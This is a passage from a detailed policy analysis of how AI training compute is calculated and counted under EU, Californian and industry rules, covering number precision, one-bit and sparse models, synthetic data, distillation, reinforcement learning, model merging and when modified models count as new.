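Precision still matters in the hardware-based estimate, where the peak speed and the utilisation must refer to the same number format. If they don't, the estimate for DeepSeek-V3 is off by a factor of about two. Its pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. For this kind of work, the H800 has the same peak speeds as the H100, which are 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second at 16 bits and 1.98 × 10^15 at 8 bits.

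Running at the full 16-bit peak for that long, the chips would have performed 9.5 × 10^24 operations. The usual formula, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, gives 3.3 × 10^24. Utilisation was therefore about 35% of the 16-bit peak, or 17% of the 8-bit peak. Either figure leads back to the right total, but only with its own peak:

| Utilisation | Peak speed in the calculation | Estimated training compute |
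|---|---|---|
| 34.6% (of the 16-bit peak) | 16-bit | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 17.3% (of the 8-bit peak) | 8-bit | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 34.6% (of the 16-bit peak) | 8-bit | 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 17.3% (of the 8-bit peak) | 16-bit | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP |

Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek reported utilisation of 38.9% when counting attention only to earlier tokens, and 43.7% when counting attention to later tokens too. The lower figure gives 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the formula's result mainly because the formula omits attention. Zhao and colleagues count about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 222 billion from the formula. Their measured speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips also implies 2.67 million chip-hours for the whole data set, almost exactly the reported total.

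Both of DeepSeek's utilisation figures are percentages of the 16-bit peak speed, although most of the multiplications used 8 bits. Erben and colleagues advise using the peak speed for the number format used in training. Someone following that advice could combine the 8-bit peak with 43.7% and get 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is twice the correct result for that way of counting attention and not far below the European threshold. The European Commission, which asks for a peak speed and a utilisation rate, could prevent this error by adding a sentence saying that both must refer to the same format.

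### One-bit models

In *BitNet*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023) reduced each parameter in a model's main layers to a single bit, either +1 or −1. Multiplying by these values only keeps or reverses a sign, so a suitable chip could run the layers almost entirely with additions. The values passing through the layers are 8-bit integers, so the additions take little computation. Training still needs a high-precision copy of each parameter, because most adjustments are too small to flip a sign alone and have to accumulate. The software converts this copy to single bits during each forward pass.

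Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of six in the training formula could fall to 0.16 for such models. They used the BitNet paper's energy estimates for models with 30 billion parameters processing 512 tokens. The arithmetic takes an estimated 7.66 joules in an ordinary 16-bit model and 0.20 joules in BitNet, a ratio of 38.3. They divided six by that ratio to get 0.16.

This treats a saving in energy as a reduction in operations. BitNet avoids nearly all the multiplications, but both models perform about 1.5 × 10^13 additions on the 512 tokens. BitNet's additions use less energy because adding two 8-bit integers takes about 0.007 picojoules, compared with 0.16 picojoules for two 16-bit floating-point numbers. A factor of 0.16 would also mean less than one operation per parameter per token, which is impossible if the model uses every parameter.

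The energy estimates cover only the forward pass, but four of the six operations in the formula belong to the backward pass. Erben and colleagues describe their result as a formula for inference, which means running a finished model, but the factor of six is for training.

An energy ratio also depends on the chip and the baseline. For the same BitNet model, the ratio is about 32 on older chips and about 130 against a 32-bit model. *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024) reports a ratio of 71.4 for a later version of BitNet. The corresponding factors range from 0.05 to 0.19, although the number of operations barely changes.

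The factor of 0.16 conflicts with the equal-counting rule that Erben and colleagues recommend in the same study. If operations were weighted by energy, a 16-bit operation would count for only about 30% of a 32-bit one. Erben and colleagues also advise providers to count the operations actually performed in one-bit models, which is the better approach. Even if a chip replaced every multiplication by +1 or −1 with a change of sign, training would still take at least four operations per parameter per token: one addition in the forward pass, another to carry the error back, and a multiplication and an addition to calculate the parameter's adjustment. On today's chips the software probably performs the multiplications anyway, in which case training still takes six operations per parameter per token.

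Training a one-bit model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP at six operations per parameter per token, or 1.2 × 10^25 at four. Both totals are above the European threshold. At 0.16 operations per parameter per token, the total would be 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below it.

One-bit models perform too well to justify such a large discount. *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 2 billion parameters, each restricted to −1, 0 or +1, trained on 4 trillion tokens. The model averaged 54.2 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 55.2 for Qwen2.5 1.5B, which matches the Commission's Model D in size and training data. The ordinary formula gives the one-bit model 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, a bit under a third of Model D's compute. With the factor of 0.16, it would appear to have come within a point of Qwen's score using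 less than 1% of the compute.

### Chips that skip zeros

NVIDIA's chips can also save work through 2:4 sparsity, a pattern in which two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero. The chip skips the multiplications by zero and finishes a layer in about half the time. NVIDIA's advertised peak speeds often include the skipped operations. For example, the H100's data sheet lists 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits, which is twice the peak without sparsity, and a footnote states that the figure assumes sparsity.

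Using the advertised figure for an ordinary training run doubles the estimate. For Llama 3.1 405B at 40% utilisation, the result would be 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP, just short of California's threshold, instead of 4.4 × 10^25. The mistake is hard to spot because the H100's 16-bit peak with sparsity equals its 8-bit peak without it.

If a developer trains with 2:4 sparsity, only operations on non-zero parameters should count, and Erben and colleagues recommend using the corresponding peak speed, which is the lower one. A layer of 4,096 by 4,096 with half its parameters set to zero has 8.4 million left, which take 16.8 million operations per token in the forward pass. The chip does half the operations of a full layer in half the time, so it performs real operations no faster than it would with a full layer. Using the higher peak would count the skipped operations too.

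### Integer and floating-point operations

Executive Order 14110 and California's SB 53 include integer operations, while the EU AI Act names only floating-point ones. This difference could matter for one-bit models. In the example with 200 billion parameters, one of the four remaining operations per parameter per token is an integer addition. The total is 1.2 × 10^25 operations under the US wording, but 9 × 10^24 under a literal reading of the EU text, which is below the Act's threshold.

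The European Commission could argue that the integer additions count too, because the Act's definition covers any operation "involving floating-point numbers" and BitNet multiplies the result of each long sum by a floating-point scale factor. That would be a strained reading, since there is only one floating-point multiplication after thousands of integer additions. The equal-counting rule doesn't settle whether the additions count, because it concerns floating-point precision.

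The difference between floating-point and integer arithmetic almost disappears at 4 bits. All the values in the 4-bit floating-point format are multiples of 0.5, so doubling them gives the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12, and halving each block's scale factor cancels the change. A chip could therefore do the same multiplications with integers and get the same results. A threshold that depends on which kind of arithmetic the chip uses would be easy to avoid, so the US wording is better. The Commission could read the Act the same way in its guidelines, but a provider could challenge that reading in court unless legislators changed the Act's definition.

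## Which computation belongs to a model's training total

Developing a large model takes much more computation than the main training run. A developer may also generate artificial training text, train other models to grade or teach the new one, run experiments that it later abandons, and test the model at every stage. Rules on training compute differ in how much of this work they count, which can determine how a model near a threshold is classified.

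### What five texts include

Several of the disputed activities involve a second model, which may write synthetic training data or act as the teacher in distillation. The teacher gives a probability for every possible next token, and a student model learns to reproduce those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes many answers (called rollouts) to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When no simple program can judge the answers, developers often train a reward model to do it.

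Recital 111 of the AI Act gives only three examples of work that counts: pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's guidelines and the JRC compute report by Erben and colleagues are much more detailed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, gives its recommendations in its 2024 *Issue Brief*. California's law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) counts the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications".

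| Computation | Recital 111 | Commission guidelines | JRC compute report | Frontier Model Forum | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts | Counts | No specific rule | Counts |
| Reinforcement-learning rollouts | Probably count | Count under the general rule | Count | No specific rule | Probably count |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts | Counts unless the data is public | Does not count if the data is reusable | No specific rule | No specific rule |
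| Discarded samples | No specific rule | Count unless the data is public | Do not count | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Reward models | No specific rule | Training them does not count | Running them counts; training them usually does not | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Distillation | No specific rule | Training the student counts; training the teacher does not | Training the student and running the teacher count; training the teacher does not | No specific rule | No specific rule |
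| Failed experiments | No specific rule | Do not count | Do not count | Do not count | No specific rule |
| Evaluations | Probably do not count | Do not count | Do not count | No specific rule | No specific rule |

The two European documents disagree because they use different tests. The Commission says providers should generally include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, then lists exceptions. Erben and colleagues count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

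Definitions of training compute appear to differ on whether to count data filtering. Suppose a developer runs a model with 8 billion parameters over 15 trillion tokens of web text to find the best pages. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission's general rule seems to count this compute, because better data makes a better model and none of the listed exceptions covers filtering. Erben and colleagues exclude it as data preprocessing.

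They would also let providers skip detailed tracking of small items that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. If these items are also left out of the total, a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, 19% of it in small items, would have a reported total of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold for systemic risk. The Commission did not adopt this rule. It also does not exempt training that aims to make a model safer. Erben and colleagues advise against such an exemption because safety training can also improve capabilities and is often hard to distinguish from capability training.

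California's law leaves most of the disputed items open. It lists what the total "shall include", so other items may count as well. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027 and every year after, and could use these recommendations to propose rules on synthetic data and distillation.

### The Commission's two definitions of training compute

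For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, the European Commission defines training compute as the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". For a model with systemic risk, it means the cumulative total, which also includes work such as generating private synthetic data. This looks circular, because a provider needs the total to find out whether its model poses systemic risk, but must already know that to choose the right total.

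The guidelines avoid circularity by also applying the cumulative definition "for the purpose of assessing whether" a model poses systemic risk. A provider therefore compares its model's direct total with 10^23 FLOP, the criterion for general-purpose models, and its cumulative total with 10^25 FLOP.

Suppose a small model took 8 × 10^22 FLOP to train, and generating its private synthetic data took another 5 × 10^22. The cumulative total is 1.3 × 10^23, but the lower criterion uses only the direct total, so the model falls below it. Small developers therefore don't need to trace where their data came from.

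Under the two definitions, a larger model's official training compute can change without any further training. A model with a direct total of 8 × 10^24 and a cumulative total of 1.1 × 10^25 exceeds the threshold, so its training compute is the higher figure. If the provider later convinces the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk, the lower figure applies again. The change also affects downstream modifiers, because their one-third criterion depends on the base model's training compute.

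The direct total closely resembles cumulative compute, which Erben and colleagues proposed defining as the computation "directly contributing to parameter updates". The Commission in effect adopted their wording for the lower threshold and a broader definition for the higher one. Erben and colleagues expressly include reinforcement-learning rollouts, while the Commission doesn't explain whether its direct total includes them.

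### Synthetic data and rejected samples

Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, a third of what it takes to train a model of the same size on that text. Generating synthetic data can still take more computation than training on it, because developers often generate many samples and keep only the best. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens and the developer keeps 1 trillion. Generating all 10 trillion takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, while training another model of the same size on the 1 trillion kept takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

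The European Commission counts all 2 × 10^24 FLOP if the data isn't public. It reasons that the developer could not have selected the best samples without generating the others. It counts the compute used to run the generating model but not the compute used to train it.

Erben and colleagues would leave out both if the data is reusable. In their view, generating data is like compiling any other data set, which keeps its value and can be used for many models. An auditor also can't reliably tell whether a data set contains synthetic text or which model wrote it. UltraFeedback, a public collection of graded answers, drew on 17 models, and the compute figures for many of them are not public. Finally, a company that generates its own data should not have a higher total than one that buys the same data.

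These are good practical objections, but Recital 111 names synthetic data generation as an example of work that counts, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge, so the Commission could hardly have excluded it entirely. The AI Office's April 2025 draft allowed reasonable estimates for purchased data, since a buyer may not know how many samples the seller rejected. The final guidelines have no special rule for purchased data, but they let providers use any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30%.

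The amount of synthetic data varies greatly between projects. According to Epoch AI, generating data for Microsoft's phi-4 with OpenAI's GPT-4o took about 25% as much computation as pre-training. Epoch AI calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. It also notes that some uses of models don't fit the usual idea of synthetic data. For example, Moonshot used models to build practice environments for Kimi K2, including tasks, tools and grading criteria.

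Two of the Commission's exceptions create odd incentives. The first excludes compute used to generate publicly accessible data, because such data may be indistinguishable from other public text. That makes sense for text a developer finds on the web, but the exception also covers data the developer generated itself. A developer could therefore lower its total by 2 × 10^24 FLOP by publishing the trillion tokens it had selected, without changing the model.

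The Commission also excludes compute used for failed data-generation experiments if the developer discards all the results. If the developer keeps one sample in a hundred, the compute for the whole batch counts. Some such boundary is unavoidable, since only the kept samples can have affected the model, but a developer close to the threshold would have a reason to discard a mediocre batch completely.

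### Teachers that do not count

The European Commission excludes the compute used to train a teacher model from the student model's total. Epoch AI, in a 2025 essay written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, argues that a total calculated this way leaves out much of what makes the student capable. Its example is DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% of the teacher's compute to train. Counting the teacher's training would make DistilBERT's total about 34 times as high.

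Distillation is also common among much larger models. Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models with help from a larger one called Behemoth. A developer could train a teacher with 10^26 FLOP, keep it for internal use, and release a student with a training total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If the student came close to the teacher's abilities, a regulator would get little warning of them from the student's total.

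If the teacher's training compute were added to every student's total, any model distilled from a teacher above the threshold would also exceed it, including a one-billion-parameter model for phones that could never match the teacher. Counting only a fraction would be more accurate than counting all or none of it, but Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to work out how much of a teacher's training a student has benefited from.

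The exclusion is therefore defensible for a rule that adds up operations, but it leaves a serious gap in coverage. The Commission can close the gap in individual cases by designating a student model as posing systemic risk. It would find such cases more easily if providers had to name the teacher model and state its training compute next to the student's total.

Running the teacher takes compute beyond what was used to train it. A teacher with 300 billion active parameters that processes 1 trillion tokens for its student performs about 6 × 10^23 operations. The Commission's exception covers only compute used to train the teacher, so the compute used to run it should count under the general rule. Erben and colleagues also count it, because they regard the teacher's probabilities as tailored to the student. That fits poorly with how they treat synthetic data, because a developer can store a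 teacher's probabilities for a fixed text and use them for several students. The probabilities may therefore be as reusable as text the teacher has written.

The Commission excludes the computation used to train reward models. If a reward model doesn't change while the main model trains, Erben and colleagues also exclude its training and count only the computation used to run it. In a generative adversarial network, one model produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones, so each improves the other. Erben and colleagues would count the training of both, while the Commission makes no exception for models that train each other.

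### AlphaGo Zero and Tülu 405B

Erben and colleagues test their definition on two very different cases. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, spent more than 99% of its computation searching for moves in games against itself. The search found better moves than the program's network would have chosen alone, and training adjusted the network to predict them. The improved network then guided the next search.

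Erben and colleagues count the whole search toward the training total. The moves it produced reflected the network's abilities at the time, so they would have been much less useful for training a different program. The Commission's general rule gives the same result, at least if the games aren't public.

Tülu 405B is a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, a US research organisation that published its training method in detail. One stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer good answers to bad ones without a separate reward model. The developers collected answers to a set of prompts, some from other models and some from the model they were about to train. Another capable model graded the answers, and the developers paired better answers with worse ones. They then used a frozen copy of the model to calculate each answer's probability. Training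 raised the probability of the better answer and lowered that of the worse one, relative to the frozen copy.

Under Erben and colleagues' criteria, producing the answers and grades doesn't count because they are reusable data, but calculating the frozen copy's probabilities does because they are useful only for this model. Training takes six operations per parameter per token and the frozen copy takes two, so the total for 150 million tokens and 405 billion parameters is about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. Training the original model took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 80,000 times as much.

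DPO raised the average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2, a noticeable gain for an amount of compute small enough for a regulator to ignore. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that such techniques can greatly improve particular abilities, and they would let the regulator ask for details of a technique even when it accounts for a negligible share of total compute.

Erben and colleagues exclude the compute used to generate Tülu's answers because other developers could reuse the answers. This is hard to reconcile with counting the compute used to generate AlphaGo Zero's moves. The model being trained wrote some of Tülu's answers, so those answers depended on its state just as the moves depended on the Go network. Developers can also train new models on the answers that a reasoning model writes during reinforcement learning, yet Erben and colleagues count the compute used to generate those. Reusability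 is a matter of degree, so people applying this test will reach different results.

### The growing share of reinforcement learning

When legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on example answers took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of its pre-training compute. At that level, the rules for counting later training hardly affected the total.

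Reasoning models changed this. They learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. After 8,000 steps of this training, DeepSeek's R1-Zero had improved its score on AIME, a mathematics competition for US school students, from 10% to 71%. Epoch AI estimates that the model's reinforcement learning used one fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model, DeepSeek-V3. For the related R1 model, Erben and colleagues estimate that training after pre-training used about 20% of the total compute, which would be about a quarter of the pre-training compute. Pre-training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the two estimates come to 6.6 × 10^23 and 8.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

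Epoch AI guesses that reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, which was probably its base model. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, o1 scored 77% in its high-effort setting, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI concludes that reasoning training improved the model far more per operation than further pre-training would have. However, the comparison overstates the effect of training because o1 also used more computation on each answer.

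Epoch AI found in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pre-training was growing fourfold to fivefold a year. It expected reasoning training to make up most of the total soon. Growth that fast can only be temporary, because even at tenfold every five months, reasoning compute would grow 1,000-fold in 15 months, from a tenth of the compute of a pre-training run to 100 times as much as that run.

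DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows why the accounting rules now matter more. Its pre-training alone used just under the European threshold, within 3% of it, and the final model then learned by imitating specialist models. If training the specialists took a fifth as much compute as pre-training, the proportion for R1-Zero, the total would be about 1.16 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold. But the European Commission's exception for distillation means the developer need not count the compute used to train the specialists, because they served as teachers. If the developer had instead trained the final model directly by reinforcement learning in all the specialists' fields, that training would count.

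Recital 111 refers to work done before deployment, but the Commission expects providers to monitor compute throughout a model's life, including after release. A provider that released a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and updated it every three months, using 3 × 10^23 FLOP each time, would cross the threshold with the fourth update.

### Merged models and recycled experts

Developers can merge several trained models of identical design into one by averaging each parameter across them. Erben and colleagues recommend adding up the compute for all the merged models but counting shared compute only once. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, trains one copy further on code and another on medicine, using 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP for each, and then merges the two copies. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Adding the full training compute of both copies would count the pre-training twice and give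 1.7 × 10^25.

Many developers also average several saved versions from a single training run. Averaging them adds almost nothing to the training total, because each version includes all the training of the one before it.

The European Commission likewise includes the "training compute used to train the combined model weights". It doesn't explain how to treat a shared base model, but a total of the computation actually used should count that model's training only once. The total may still overstate how much merging improves a model, since Erben and colleagues note that abilities usually grow much less than compute.

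The rules conflict over mixture-of-experts models that developers build from existing models. For most mixture-of-experts models, including DeepSeek-V3, developers train all the experts together from the start, which raises no special problem. But a developer can also take several finished models, use their layers as experts and train a router to choose between them. Erben and colleagues consider a developer that combines ten models of 10^25 FLOP each in this way. They recommend counting only the compute of the largest model, 10^25 FLOP, because the combination mostly uses abilities the models already had.

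The Commission's text implies a total of 10^26. Its rule on combined weights covers models that developers create "through integrating pre-existing model weights", and the new model contains all ten sets of weights. In its April 2025 draft, the AI Office explicitly named the mixture-of-experts technique and included the compute for all the original models. The final guidelines no longer mention the technique here, but they keep the general rule, and nothing suggests that the Commission meant to adopt the experts' alternative. The Frontier Model Forum also counts all the computation if the developer trains the combined model further as a whole.

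If the ten models share a base, the Commission's total should be lower. If the base took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and each specialist took another 10^24, the total would be 1.9 × 10^25. Under Erben and colleagues' rule, the figure would still be 10^25. The presumption of systemic risk applies only above 10^25, so under that rule it would not apply to the combined model until the developer trained the router.

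Erben and colleagues recognise that developers could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, and suggest that regulators switch to the sum if this happens. They are inconsistent in adding up the compute for merged models and for separately trained image and text models, but taking the largest figure for experts. Using the sum in every case would be simpler and match the word "cumulative" in the Act. It would sometimes overstate a model's capability, but the provider could raise that when contesting the classification.

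The Forum counts training compute separately for models that work together but were never trained together, such as a chat model and the safety filter that receives its answers. Erben and colleagues also count models separately when a program sends each question to whichever of several models suits it best.

### One project under two sets of rules

A hypothetical project shows how much these differences can matter. A developer pre-trains a model, fine-tunes it, and trains it further by reinforcement learning with a reward model. The developer also uses a larger teacher model and generates private synthetic data, keeping one sample in ten.

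| Work | FLOP | Commission guidelines | JRC compute report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.5 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning | 1 × 10^23 | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning, writing answers | 3 × 10^23 | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning, updating the model | 9 × 10^23 | Counts | Counts |
| Running the teacher | 6 × 10^23 | Counts | Counts |
| Running the reward model | 1 × 10^23 | Counts | Counts |
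| Synthetic data, selected samples | 2 × 10^23 | Counts | Does not count |
| Synthetic data, rejected samples | 1.8 × 10^24 | Counts | Does not count |
| Training the reward model | 2 × 10^23 | Does not count | Does not count |
| Failed experiments | 1.5 × 10^24 | Does not count | Does not count |
| Evaluations | 1 × 10^23 | Does not count | Does not count |
| Training the teacher | 3 × 10^25 | Does not count | Does not count |
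| Total | 4.2 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^25 | 8.5 × 10^24 |

The model is above the European threshold under the Commission's guidelines and below it under the experts' proposal. Without the rejected samples, the Commission's total would be 8.7 × 10^24, which is also below the threshold.

The provider has other ways to get below the threshold. Publishing the selected synthetic data would reduce the Commission's total to 8.5 × 10^24. The provider could also argue that the exceptions for teachers and reward models cover running them as well as training them, which would reduce it to 9.8 × 10^24. The wording doesn't support this argument, since both exceptions refer to compute "used to train" those models, but one more sentence in the guidelines would settle the question.

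Counting the teacher's training, as Epoch AI's criticism might suggest, would raise the Commission's total to about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. No other choice in the table has nearly as large an effect. The activities named in California's SB 53 add up to 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and even the whole project, including the teacher, is below the state's threshold of 10^26.

### Why running a finished model does not count

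None of these rules counts the computation a finished model uses to answer users. Ansari found the same gap in Executive Order 14110 and in Britain's emerging code of practice for frontier AI. The AI Office's April 2025 draft explicitly excluded methods that improve a model only while it is running, such as scaffolding. Scaffolding is software that gives a model tools and divides a task into steps.

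The computation used to run a finished model is excluded from its training total mainly because the amount isn't fixed. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer, and 1,000 times as many if it reasons for a million tokens first. If its users together generate a trillion tokens a day, it performs 2 × 10^23 operations a day and reaches 10^25 after 50 days. If these operations counted, the training total would grow with the model's popularity while its parameters and abilities stayed the same.

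A regulator would also have trouble deciding who is responsible. Erben and colleagues leave this computation out of a threshold for developers because the companies and people who use a model decide how much of it to use for each answer. The developer of an open model has no record of it.

Leaving out the computation used to run a model has a drawback, because that computation can add a lot to what the model achieves. Epoch AI points to OpenAI's o3, which performed much better with tools than without them, and to Claude Code, Anthropic's program for turning its Claude models into coding assistants. A regulator could account for this by testing a model with the tools and the amount of reasoning that users are likely to have, without adding the operations to the training total.

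The computation a model uses to write answers counts toward the training total if the answers are for reinforcement learning, but not if they are only for users. Conversations with users can fall into both categories, because a developer may save the model's answers and train the next model on them. The European Commission's rule on private synthetic data, taken literally, would then include the computation used to write those answers. At a trillion tokens a day, ten days of saved answers would add 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Recital 111 supports excluding this computation, because the developer ran the model to serve its customers and not to improve its successor.

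## When a modified model counts as a new model

Pre-training takes most of the computation used to make a typical model, so developers reuse pre-trained models as often as they can. A company might fine-tune one base model into a chat model, a coding model and a reasoning model. If it publishes these three and the base model at 16, 8 and 4 bits per parameter, it has twelve versions. It can then merge two of them or train a smaller model to imitate one. Other companies can do the same with any model whose parameters they can download. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or otherwise modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024.

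A regulator has to decide whether such versions are one model or many. The answer determines which computation counts toward a total and which company has to document the result. Recital 97 of the AI Act says that developers may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models", but the Act doesn't specify how large the change must be. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes that the Commission's guidelines don't clearly define an AI model either, so it is unclear whether the rules cover some modified models.

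### The lifecycle rule

The European Commission has one rule for a model's original provider and another for everyone else. For the original provider, the model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run. It remains the same model whatever the provider, or someone acting on its behalf, later does to it, before or after release. Under the April 2025 draft, a provider's own modification could create a new model. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the draft with the final text and explains that the final text rules this out.

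Under this rule, a provider can't reset a model's compute total by changing its version number. If it pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and later uses 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to improve it, the total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP and the provider has to notify the Commission, even if it sells the improved version under a new name. The provider only has to keep one set of documentation up to date for each model instead of starting again with every release, but it must continue assessing any systemic risk for as long as the model is in use.

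A drawback of the lifecycle rule is that it gives new versions of older models more time to comply. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and the European Commission applies this deadline to such models "throughout their entire lifecycle". A version released in late 2026 therefore has the later deadline if it derives from the pre-training run behind a model already on the market in July 2025, but an equally capable version from a new run does not.

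It is also unclear how to add up compute when a provider trains several versions of the same base model. Suppose the base model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the provider uses another 8 × 10^23 FLOP to train each of three specialist versions. If all the versions are one model, a literal reading gives a total of 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold for systemic risk. But each version took only 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, including the base model's training, and gained nothing from the specialist training of the others. The Commission's general rule counts compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, which favours using the highest total for any single version.

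Distillation and merging make it harder to tell whether a model is new. A quantized copy is clearly the same model, but a distilled student model is probably a new one if it had its own large pre-training run. If a provider merges models from two pre-training runs, the guidelines don't specify which lifecycle the merged model continues.

### Product names and pre-training runs

Under the Commission's rule, product names are a poor guide to how many models a provider has. DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro and V4-Flash separately, so the name DeepSeek-V4 covers two models with separate training totals. DeepSeek-V3, R1-Zero and R1 share a pre-training run, so they count as one model, even though reinforcement learning made R1-Zero far better at competition mathematics than its base model.

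A provider may also keep a product name while replacing the model behind it. If the new model comes from a new pre-training run, its compute total starts from zero and it needs its own documentation. If a chatbot sends easy questions to a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and hard ones to a separately trained model with 7 × 10^24, each is below the European threshold, even though together they used 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

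It is less clear whether training that continues from old parameters produces a new model. A provider could take a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and train it on new data for another 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more like a second pre-training run than an update. The Commission's wording seems to make this the same model. The classification affects the compliance deadline and whether the provider needs new documentation, but not the compute total, because the guidelines also count the compute used to train any existing parameters that a new model starts from. Outsiders usually can't tell from a version's name which pre-training run it came from, so it would help if providers gave each large run an identifier and listed it with every release.

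### The one-third criterion

The European Commission's guidelines call a company that modifies another provider's model a downstream modifier. The company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute, the Commission treats that as an indication of such a change.

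The threshold is relative because modifying a large model takes more compute than making the same change to a small one. Suppose a base model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 21 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. A modifier who trains all the model's parameters reaches a third of that compute, 3 × 10^24 FLOP, after about 7 trillion tokens. For a model with 7 billion parameters and the same training data, the threshold is 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which the modifier also reaches after about 7 trillion tokens. The criterion in effect compares the amount of new training data with the original amount.

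Training an adapter on a frozen model takes about four operations per parameter per token instead of six. The modifier could therefore use nearly 11 trillion tokens, half the original amount, before reaching a third of the original training compute.

The Commission expects a modification this large to use data that should appear in a public summary, and to change the model in ways that matter to the companies building on it. If the base model has systemic risk, it also considers that the original provider couldn't reasonably foresee how the modification would change that risk. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion, which it describes as primarily forward-looking.

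According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, the much stricter April 2025 draft set a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a third of the 10^22 then proposed for general-purpose models. Someone modifying the 70-billion-parameter model would have reached that threshold after training on about 8 billion tokens. Under the final criterion, they can use almost 1,000 times as much data.

A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification and the data used for it. If the base model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, so the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on all the extra duties for such models.

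A company can also become a model's provider without modifying the model. If the original provider clearly excludes use in the EU and another company builds the model into a product it sells there, the Commission treats that company as the provider.

### Which test decides

The European Commission calls the one-third figure "indicative" in its guidelines, but its *General FAQ* says more definitely that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. A company that reads only the FAQ might conclude that smaller modifications never make it a provider.

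Lawyers and compliance specialists mostly give priority to the broader test of significant change. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* calls it the core test and the compute figure a rule of thumb. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion and notes that a modification can change a model's risks without much computation. This is the better reading, because the guidelines make significant change the rule and offer the compute figure only as a sign that a change is significant.

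Many products built on a model don't modify it in this sense. Endal and colleagues describe a company that sold chatbots based on OpenAI's GPT-4, with its own instructions and a search tool that added passages from customers' documents to each question. The company didn't change GPT-4's parameters and concluded that it wasn't the model's provider, although it sold the service under its own brand.

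Fine-tuning through an API, an online connection to a model on the original provider's computers, is harder to classify. The customer chooses the training examples, but the provider runs the training and usually keeps the resulting parameters. The European Commission would decide case by case who made the modification, and suggests that control over the parameters may be an important factor. If the original provider counts as the modifier, the customer's version is part of the original model's lifecycle and the one-third criterion doesn't apply.

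### When the modifier doesn't know the base model's compute

The one-third criterion depends on the base model's training compute, which many providers keep secret. If the modifier can't be expected to know this figure and can't estimate it, the European Commission substitutes a fixed threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP for a base model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

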